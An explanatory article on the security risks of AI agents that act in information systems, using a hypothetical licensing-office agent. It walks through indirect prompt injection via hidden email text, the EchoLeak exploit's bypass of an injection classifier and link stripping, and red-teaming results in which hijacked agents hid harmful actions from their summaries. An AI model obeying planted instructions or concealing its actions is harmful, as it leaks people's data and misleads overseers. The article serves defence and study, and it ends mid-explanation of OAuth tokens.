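# Security risks of AI agents that take actions within information systems

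## What changes when a model can act

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, in repeated steps, to reach a goal. The model is usually a large language model, the kind used in chatbots, and the tools are ordinary software such as an email account, a database or a command line. When a model only generates text, a person reads it and decides whether to act on it. The same model can be used either way, depending on the software around it. The difference matters for security because an error that would have given a reader a bad answer can, in an agent, delete a record or send a letter before anyone has looked.

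Definitions of "AI agent" differ. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the developer of the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) is stricter and requires the model to decide for itself how to reach the goal, whereas older automation follows a fixed script. The stricter definition is more useful for security because it excludes fixed scripts. These can also do damage, but their owners can read in advance every step they might take.

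A hypothetical city licensing office handles permits for cafés and market stalls, and applicants write in by email. The office has given an AI agent four tools, which read the mailbox, search the case files, write decisions to the licence register and send replies. The case files hold home addresses, inspection reports and the occasional criminal-record check. Inspectors and the public rely on the register to know who may trade.

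### The agent loop

Developers call the core of an agent the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an agent running the licensing office would follow the same steps. Suppose a café owner writes to ask for six tables on the pavement.

1. A goal arrives, in this case a standing instruction to deal with new applications. Software around the model assembles a prompt containing the office's rules, a description of each tool, and the goal.
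2. The model reads this text, its context, and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as reading the newest email.
3. The surrounding software executes the request. The model itself never touches the mailbox.
4. The software appends the result, the café owner's email, to the context and queries the model again.
5. The model now requests a search of the case files for the café's address, then a register entry approving six tables, then a reply to the owner. Each request goes round the same circuit.
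6. The loop stops when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, perhaps a line reporting that it has approved the application and told the applicant.

That makes four tool calls. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds between a user's message and its own closing message, and nobody fixes the number beforehand. The closing message is the model's own summary of its work, so it is a poor guide to what happened for an officer who reads nothing else. The agent's output also includes any changes its tool calls make to its surroundings. For a coding agent, the main output is often the code it has written or edited on the machine. In the licensing office, it is the register entry and the email.

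The context grows with every pass. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a mistake at the second step, such as the wrong café, can still be there as a premise at the ninth. Tool results also enter the same context as the office's own rules. Codex attaches a role to the messages in its prompt, ranking system text above developer text and developer text above user text, but the model still processes one long sequence. The café owner's email is untrusted content, meaning anything an agent reads that someone outside the organisation could have written or altered. A prompt injection occurs when such content includes text that the model treats as an instruction.

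Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it operates under), the tools, and the environment (where the agent runs and which files and systems it can access). It warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model if one of the other parts is badly set up. Protection can also vary by tool within the same agent. Codex has a sandbox that limits which files and networks a command can touch, but the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

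### With nobody in between

If the licensing office instead uses a model that only generates text, an officer pastes in the café owner's email and asks for a draft decision. She may notice if the model has confused two cafés. Even if she doesn't, she still types the entry into the register and sends the decision herself.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together, makes the same distinction. It separates generative AI, which produces content for people to use or act on, from agentic AI, which connects to other software and can act without them. CAICT's *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a report on AI agents in government from a Chinese state research institute and Peking University, describes the change as a move from being able to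 talk to being able to get things done.

A privilege is a right to read, change or run something in a system. The officer acts with her own privileges, while the agent acts with whatever privileges the office has given it. The office will be tempted to give it access to all the case files, because nobody knows which file the next application will need. An agent's reach is all the data and functions that its privileges and tools let it touch, directly or through other systems. The officer may well have the same privileges, but she uses them on one case at a time, and she would probably question why an application for café tables required her to open forty other files. The six agencies hold that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

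In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasts around 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts work until it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. By default, a person approves each action, but experienced users let the agent run without this check more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approve every action automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share passes 40%.

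Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they are watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which is reasonable for code. The interpretation applies less well to an office that sends letters, because an interruption can stop the next letter but can't recall one already sent. Human involvement also falls as tasks get more complex. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

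Whether anyone can undo the effect of an action depends heavily on the job. Anthropic's researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a human somewhere in the loop. These figures are reassuring but have limitations. Claude classified the calls, privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their files. The licensing agent makes four calls per application and one of them is an email, so a quarter of its actions are irreversible. The register entry is partly reversible. An officer can correct it in a minute, but she cannot restore the inspection that a colleague cancelled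 because of it.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

US law names three security objectives for information systems, and NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a 2004 standard from the US standards agency, spells out what it means to lose each. A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorised disclosure of information. A loss of integrity is its unauthorised modification or destruction. A loss of availability is a disruption of access to information or a system, or of its use. In the licensing office the failures might look like this:

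| | With a text-generating model | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | A draft letter to the café owner quotes another applicant's criminal-record check, and the officer sends it without reading closely | The agent attaches another applicant's file to its reply and sends it |
| Integrity | A draft decision gives the wrong expiry date, and the officer copies it into the register | The agent misreads a search result and marks forty valid licences as revoked |
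| Availability | The model's service goes down for a morning, and officers write their own letters | The agent repeats a failing search until the case-file database stops responding to anyone |

When the model only generates text, an officer either carries out the harmful step or works around the problem. Confidentiality is a partial exception. If the office put a chatbot on its public website with case files in its context, the chatbot could leak them directly to a stranger, and the harm is done once the stranger reads them. The runaway search closely resembles a problem described in the six agencies' guidance, in which agents keep replanning and handing subtasks to one another until the growing number of tool calls strains the system.

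Any of these losses is a system compromise if it happened because someone or something acted without authority. Authority here can mean technical permission or the office's approval. The licensing agent has permission to write to the register, so the database will accept forty revocations and the log will show a legitimate account making permitted changes, even though nobody in the office authorised them. Ordinary access controls check whether an account may make a change, but they cannot check whether the office wanted it.

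How much protection a system needs depends on how bad such a loss would be, and governments were grading systems on that basis long before agents. Graded protection assigns each system or class of data a level by the harm its compromise would cause, and requires stronger controls at higher levels. In the United States, NIST uses three levels, low, moderate and high, which correspond to limited, serious, and severe or catastrophic harm to an organisation or to individuals. China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS) makes it a legal duty to grade systems from level 1 to level 5. Grading is attractive partly because no government can afford to protect a parks department's website as heavily as a tax database. It also provides what NIST calls a common framework for expressing security, so that an office and its auditor mean the same thing by the same level. Agents fall under these regimes more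 or less by default. The six agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their established cyber security frameworks, and CAICT lists graded protection among the mandatory requirements for government agents.

### Agents already in public offices

The licensing office is invented, but similar systems are already in use. In March 2026 the Futian district of Shenzhen launched a set of "digital employees" built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. According to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026), when someone applies to change a health permit, the system downloads and reviews seven types of document and gives staff an opinion within minutes, while the manual pre-review could take a full working day. In England, a county council's agent checked nearly 7,500 uploaded documents in its first eight months, flagging wrong photographs, dates of birth and proofs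 of address, as Lepone reported in *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications* (2026). In both places the agent's findings go to a person before the decision.

Ukraine has gone further. Since September 2025, an agent called Diia.AI on the state's online services portal has delivered services inside a chat, starting with income certificates. A citizen types a request in plain language and receives the document in their account and by email. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reports more than 200,000 users and over 6,000 certificates as of March 2026. Two months later, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) announced residency certificates and traffic-fine notices with a payment link, with the agent still in open beta testing. The ministry says that personal data stays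 inside Diia's secured perimeter. Automating a certificate that goes only to the person it describes also carries fairly little risk, less than automating a licence that lets someone trade.

The United Arab Emirates' industry ministry has redesigned 19 services, including industrial permits, for Mira, a government assistant due in March 2027 that will carry out procedures on a customer's behalf. Technical Review Middle East's *Agentic AI cuts UAE industrial service processing to five minutes* reports that the redesign cut processing from five days to five minutes. Those five days presumably included both queueing and checks by a person, and only the queueing can be cut without losing anything.

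CAICT's researchers judged in December 2025 that government agents were still at an early stage, with many scattered trials and little use at scale. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Checking the photograph on a bus pass probably qualifies. A certificate of someone's income fits that description less easily, and the licensing agent does not fit it, because its files contain criminal-record checks and it has the power to grant a permit.

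## How text an agent reads can take control of it

A language model's context contains both the office's rules and the café owner's email, which the model processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one to the end and repeats. It generates a request to search the case files in the same way, and every token in the context can influence that request. If an office rule requires the agent to check each address and an email contains an instruction to skip the check, both affect the model's prediction.

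Role labels like those in Codex mark the difference between instructions and other text, but the model processes the labels as tokens, like the rest of its input, and follows them only because training has made it likely to. This tendency is strong in recent models, but attackers try to find wording for which it fails.

### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a flaw that web developers have known for nearly 30 years, and argues against many security engineers' assumption that the same cure will work for both.

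Programs query most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the licensing office has a public web page where anyone can look up a café by name. If a careless programmer wrote the page so that it inserts whatever a visitor types directly into an SQL command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. This could expose or alter everything in the database.

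A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a command with a gap where the name belongs, and the database works out what the command does before it reads the name, so it can treat the visitor's text only as a value. This works because databases execute commands but only store or compare data, so engineers can keep the two apart. Certain processors use the same approach against some attacks on computer memory, tagging each region with its purpose and enforcing the tag.

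Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, mark which passages are data, or scan for suspicious text, but he regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted component that outsiders can manipulate into misusing its authority. He suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

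This argument concerns what a defence can guarantee, and is little help in estimating how often attacks succeed. A parameterised query blocks every injection attempt, including those nobody has thought of yet. Training only reduces the share of attempts that succeed, though it might reduce it enough that most attackers give up, as some results from 2026 suggest. The argument is also about current models, and someone may yet design one that handles trusted and untrusted text along separate paths.

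Even that design would leave a problem that is easy to miss in the SQL comparison. The database never has to understand the café's name, but the agent has to understand the email to learn that the owner wants six tables. An applicant asking for six tables and an attacker asking for six files are both making requests, and the difference is whether the office would agree to them.

OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. David C worries mostly that companies will now build language models into most of their software without designing for injection. If they do, he expects a wave of breaches similar to the SQL injection attacks that peaked around 2010, after a decade in which websites had come to depend on databases and few had protected them.

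### An injection in the licensing office

In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the system. In an indirect injection, the attacker needs no access to the system and only has to write something it will later read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The licensing office faces the same risk because its agent is meant to read what strangers send.

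Suppose someone applies for a market stall and adds a paragraph meant for the software. The applicant words it as office procedure, with an instruction to send the files of other applicants at the same market with the acknowledgement. The applicant can make the text white on a white background, so an officer who opens the email sees an ordinary application while the mailbox tool passes the full text to the model.

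The agent reads the email during its routine inbox check. If the model treats the paragraph as an instruction, it next requests a search of the case files, as it does for every application. The search returns names, home addresses and perhaps a criminal-record check, which are also added to the context. The model then requests a reply with the files attached, and the software sends it. Finally, the agent accurately reports that it has acknowledged a stall application.

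The attacker never logged in, guessed a password or ran a program on the office's machines. The agent runs searches and sends replies all day, so a log of its tool calls would look normal to anyone who didn't compare the attachment with the application. If the model ignores the paragraph, the attacker can reword it and try again.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The theft was possible only because the agent could read private data, read text from a stranger, and send information to the outside. Willison (2025), a software developer who had seen such attacks in a dozen products, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

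An attacker needs all three parts to steal case files this way. An agent that reads strangers' email but has no access to case files can be hijacked, but it has no files to leak. An agent that reads case files and sends letters, but has no outside text in its context, gives an attacker no way to instruct it. If an agent reads both but cannot send anything out, the attacker cannot use it to get the files out. The licensing agent has all three parts because its job requires them. If the office took away its access to the mailbox, the files or the replies, staff would have to do part of the work by hand again.

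The route by which data leaves is the easiest part to overlook, because it doesn't have to be an email tool. A web address can also carry data. If a hijacked model writes a link that contains someone's home address from the case files, anyone who clicks it sends that information to whoever runs the site. Software that displays the reply may also load images automatically, and an image's web address can carry data in the same way, so the theft can happen without a click. Allowing the licensing agent to write only to applicants wouldn't help much, since the attacker is an applicant.

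The trifecta describes only the conditions for data theft. An attacker who wants a permit needs an agent that reads the application and can write to the register, but the agent doesn't need access to private data or an outbound channel. An office that removes either of these protects the confidentiality of its files but leaves its register as open to tampering as before.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents. It relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for material relevant to a question and adds it to the model's context before the model answers. Any email that seems relevant, including one from outside the organisation, can therefore enter the same context as confidential files.

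Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an attacker could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with one crafted email. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak, exposed any data in Copilot's context. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers describe it as the first "zero-click" vulnerability in an AI product, meaning that the victim doesn't have to open, click or approve anything. Microsoft states in its advisory that the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* quotes that advisory and gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

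Microsoft had anticipated attacks like this, but Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the exploit chained several bypasses. It evaded a classifier that Microsoft had built to spot injected instructions, and it got around a measure that strips links from the assistant's replies. Willison explains that the links mattered because the injected instructions made the model fetch private data and put it into a web address pointing to the attacker's server. Copilot needed no tool for sending messages because the reply on the employee's screen served as the outbound channel. An assistant is therefore not necessarily safe just because it can only answer questions.

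Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, about four months later, which is a fairly long time for such a flaw to stay open after being reported. Customers had nothing to install, and the researchers published on 11 June. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw maliciously, but EchoLeak is evidence that an attacker could use email to steal data from a widely used product made by a well-resourced company.

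### Measuring how often injections succeed

To measure how often an attack works, researchers run repeated tests in a simulated workplace. They give an agent a legitimate task and plant a hostile instruction in something it will read. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent follows the planted instruction.

AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich, is one of the standard test beds. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each test pairs a user task, such as summarising some messages, with an injection task that the attacker wants done. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task.

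In January 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its own tests on this framework in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back, so that success couldn't come merely from fitting the examples. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they had not been designed for.

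Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 81% figure are long out of date, but the jump from 11% still matters for reading newer figures because both results came from the same model. The 11% measured how the model handled attacks written before it existed. A low score on a fixed list of attacks may mean that the model is robust, or only that nobody has yet made a serious effort to break it.

CAISI also found that success rates varied a lot with the attacker's goal. It added tasks that tried to make the hijacked agent download and run a program, send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, or email personalised phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet, and the agent frequently complied. Running a malicious script often succeeded and had severe consequences. Bulk file theft succeeded less often, but averaging its results with those for sending a harmless email would understate the danger.

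#### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger test, with human attackers. The security company Gray Swan ran it as a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, together with AI developers and the British and American government institutes. The contest had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded.

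An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant checking for urgent mail mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The second requirement reflects the fact that most users read an agent's final reply and skip the log.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the final results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was compromised in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. Agents using tools, which include the licensing agent, were the most vulnerable, with a success rate of 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

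These rates are too high for ordinary conditions in one respect, because the contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. A stranger writing to the licensing office would have to guess the agent's tools and rules. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The rates are also too low in one respect, because an attack that worked but left a trace in the reply counted as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. If the licensing agent emails someone's criminal-record check to a stranger and reports this in its closing message, the office can learn of the leak, but the stranger already has the file.

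Buying a more capable model does not reliably reduce the risk. Scores on a hard science exam were only weakly related to resistance to attack (a correlation of -0.31, not statistically significant). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. A model's family and training seem to matter more. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that contests like this can help buyers choose between models. In separate tests, CAISI found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones.

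Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others too, but mostly in one direction. When the researchers ran 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 against the other models, they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These results suggest a weakness in how models in general learn to follow instructions, and they fit David C's argument better than the idea that each developer introduced a separate bug.

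### What repeated attempts do to a small number

A success rate of 1% sounds tolerable until one remembers that email is free. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p*) and the attacker makes 100 attempts (*n*), the chance that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With 300 attempts, it is about 95%.

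Two of the tests provide measurements for checking the formula. CAISI took five injection tasks and ran each attack 25 times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's results after one, ten and a hundred attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks.

| Test | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
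| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

(The last 63% matches the worked example by coincidence.) The formula is accurate for ten attempts but not for a hundred, probably because the single-attempt rate is an average over cases that differ. Suppose half of all attacks succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts each, only about 43% of the attacks have succeeded at least once, because repetition doesn't help the half that never succeed. Whenever an average combines cases with different success rates, the formula gives too high an answer, and the error is largest where a few easy cases account for most of the successes.

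The competition data suggest more directly that attempts aren't independent. When the researchers reran attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half beat the same model again, whereas an arbitrary attempt against a Claude model succeeded at most 1.3% of the time. Success therefore depends mostly on whether the attacker has found wording that works, and much less on the model's random variation between runs. This means that sending the same malicious email a hundred times helps the attacker less than the formula implies.

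An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. The rise from 11% to 81% came from people studying one model for its weaknesses. In the competition, successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for all the models, and for several the rate increased somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants had found a strategy and reused it. The licensing office has some protection that the contest lacked. Its attacker sees only the replies that come back, and David C points out that the failures needed to refine an attack can appear in logs as failed tool calls, which someone monitoring the logs could notice.

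The success of attacks on different organisations is also not independent. If a hundred city offices run the same model in similar software, an email that works against one may well work against most of the others on the same afternoon. A government that treated its offices' risks as unrelated would get the average number of break-ins about right but badly underestimate the chance of many at once.

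### The models of 2026

The competition tested models from late 2025, and newer ones resist attacks better. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a *System Card* (2026) that reports the company's tests of the model. According to The Decoder's report on the card, no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a web browser in Anthropic's own software. In a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

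Recording no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the result has a margin of error. A true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. That calculation assumes the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent will meet, and attackers don't choose their attacks at random. The test also covered Opus 5 together with the protections in Anthropic's software, so a city office that connected the model to its own mailbox tool couldn't assume the same result.

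The 2.0% already accounts for an attacker making 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the chance of success would be about 0.13% per attempt and roughly 13% after a hundred. The earlier pattern suggests that the real figure would be lower for a fixed set of attacks, but it could be higher for an attacker who adapts.

Resistance to prompt injection has not improved with every release. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Simula in Norway, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticized the card for reporting this inconspicuously beneath a reassuring headline. The analysis also notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable regressions. By September, however, Anthropic was describing Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

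GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to OpenAI figures published on 7 October 2026 and reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' email, and it means about one attack in 35 succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made 24 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Because the model resisted direct injections so much better, an office that tested its agent only by typing hostile commands into it would be far too confident in the agent's security.

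These percentages can't be used to rank the developers, because each comes from a different set of attacks under different rules. VentureBeat noted the same problem in earlier cards. Anthropic gave attack success rates for four kinds of agent, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores without showing how they changed over repeated attempts, and Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its predecessors without publishing absolute rates.

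Outside testers can run the same attacks against several developers' models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. Its attacks are based on real ones, and an attack succeeds if the agent leaks data, lets in ransomware or manipulates a system without authority. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, and says it knows of no other benchmark in which that model had been broken.

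## Whose permissions an agent uses

Even the models that best resist injection sometimes follow a planted instruction, and the damage then depends on what the agent is allowed to do at that moment. When the licensing agent requests a change to the register, the register's software checks which account the request came from (authentication) and whether that account may make the change (authorisation). To prove which account the agent is using, the software around the model attaches a credential, such as a password, key or token, to each tool call. The office has to decide whose account the agent uses.

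### Three ways to give an agent an account

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it act as a person. An officer gives it her login, or runs it on her laptop, where it can open everything her account can. Anyone who hijacks the agent can then reach her email, the shared drives and perhaps the payroll page as well as the licensing files, and the log records all of this activity under her name. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two of the agency's identity specialists, describes this sharing of credentials as common. It warns that the practice undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action so that they can't later deny it. One advantage is that the agent can't exceed the officer's own rights. If she isn't allowed to read criminal-record checks, she can't read them through the agent either.

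A service account belongs to software instead of a person, and several programs often share one. Suppose the licensing agent uses the same account as the public licence-lookup page and a monthly reporting program. The account needs enough privileges for all three, so someone who hijacks the agent also gets privileges that only the reporting program needs. The log shows the account but not which program used it. If the office disables the account to stop the attack, the public lookup page stops working too.

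The agent can also have its own identity, with its own account, credentials and privileges. A hijacker then gets only those privileges, and the office can trace the agent's actions and switch it off without affecting anything else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend this arrangement, with separate cryptographic keys for each agent and a trusted registry, so that systems refuse any unregistered agent. NIST adds that the identity should be tied to the person or system operating the agent. Otherwise the log would show that the licensing agent changed an entry, but not for whom. A separate identity doesn't limit the agent's privileges, though. An agent whose own account has administrator rights is as dangerous as one using an administrator's login, although its actions are easier to trace.

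Under any of these arrangements, an attacker may be able to steal the credential instead of steering the model. The attacker can then contact the register from another computer, where neither the model's training nor the office's rules limit what the attacker can do. A planted instruction can even cause the theft if the credential is in a file that the agent can read.

### The confused deputy

David C's description of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" goes back to a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also collected statistics on how customers used the programming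 language. To let it save these, Tymshare's staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records.

One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging notes there. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. The code that saved the notes was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the company added the permission. Checking for the billing file's name would not have helped for long, because the directory held other sensitive files and programmers would have had to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare first added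 a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the notes file instead of the file's name. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

Suppose a front-desk clerk in the licensing office may look up licences but not change them. She tells the agent that her manager has approved a year's extension for her cousin's market stall, and asks it to update the register. If the agent complies, the register's software checks the agent's account rather than hers and accepts the change. The clerk needed only a plausible request, not hidden text or a stolen password. The six agencies give a similar example, in which an insider asks an agent to install a security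 patch on every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group.

If the agent used the clerk's rights to handle the clerk's requests, the register would reject the change. This is close to Hardy's solution, and it works for colleagues because they have rights the agent can use, but the café owner has no rights in the register. The agent's job is to turn strangers' requests into register entries, so it has to use the office's authority, and the office can only limit how much of that authority the agent can use for each request. Capabilities also guarantee less for the agent than they did for Hardy's compiler, which wrote exactly where the customer told it to. If a model has one capability for reading a case file and another for sending a letter, an attacker can still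 persuade it to put the file in the letter.

### How privileges grow unnoticed

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program should have only the rights its task requires. The principle is widely accepted, but agents tend to end up with more rights than they need, often through decisions that seemed harmless at the time.

Many of the extra rights are granted at set-up, like the licensing agent's access to every case file. The six agencies mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of just those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Such rights tend to last because they don't stop the agent from working, whereas an agent with too few rights fails and someone complains.

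Software may also check an agent's permissions only at start-up and then reuse the stored, or cached, result. If the agent starts on Monday and the office withdraws its access to criminal-record checks on Tuesday, it may still read them on Wednesday. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an organisation adds another company's scheduling component to a customer-support agent and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can use sensitive account-management functions because the agent still relies on the cached permissions. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

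Static keys can keep old permissions in force for much longer. An API key is a string of characters that a program presents to use a service. NIST points out that the key doesn't prove who is presenting it, gives broad access to the service, and often sits unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the office issues a key for a two-week trial and nobody cancels it, anyone who finds it in an old log can use it a year later. When several agents share a key, each has every privilege any of them needed. Staff may also hesitate to replace a shared key because they don't know what would stop working.

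An agent can cause actions that its own permissions don't allow if other agents trust its output. Suppose a second agent reads inspection reports and tells the licensing agent which premises have passed. This inspection agent can't write to the register, but if the licensing agent grants a permit whenever it reports a pass, whoever controls the inspection agent can get permits granted. An officer reviewing the list of accounts and permissions would not find this.

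*Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to NIST from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which an agent had permission to do something it should never have been allowed to do. FDD gives no count of incidents to support "most", and the injection tests show that models themselves also fail. Limiting agents' permissions is still sound advice, because an office can withdraw a permission in an afternoon but can't retrain the model.

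### The procurement agent

The six agencies' guidance, published in May 2026, includes a hypothetical case that combines several of these problems. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and evaluates those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of its privileges. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments without triggering alerts.

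The audit log looks legitimate afterwards, and what it records is accurate. Such logs typically record the account, action, time and result. Here, the procurement agent's account approved a payment, which it has permission to do and does every day. The log has no entry for the attacker, who never used an account of their own. An auditor searching for unknown accounts, failed logins or refused requests would find nothing. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may also miss the attack, because approving payments is normal for this agent.

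Even if the agent had had its own identity, the log would have correctly attributed the payment to the agent but still omitted the attacker. A useful entry would also record whom the agent was acting for and which messages and tool results were in its context when it approved the payment. Even then, an investigator might have to work out which of fifty passages led the agent to approve it.

### Short-lived tokens for a single task

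Delegated authorisation lets one party give another limited use of its rights without sharing a password. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for this. For example, it lets someone allow a printing service to fetch their online photographs. The licensing office could use it as follows when the café owner's application arrives.

1. The office's case-management software asks an authorisation server for access on the agent's behalf. It identifies the agent, the responsible officer and the application.
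2. The server checks the office's policy and issues a token, a short piece of data with the server's digital signature. This token lets the agent read the café's file, add one register entry and send one reply within the next fifteen minutes.
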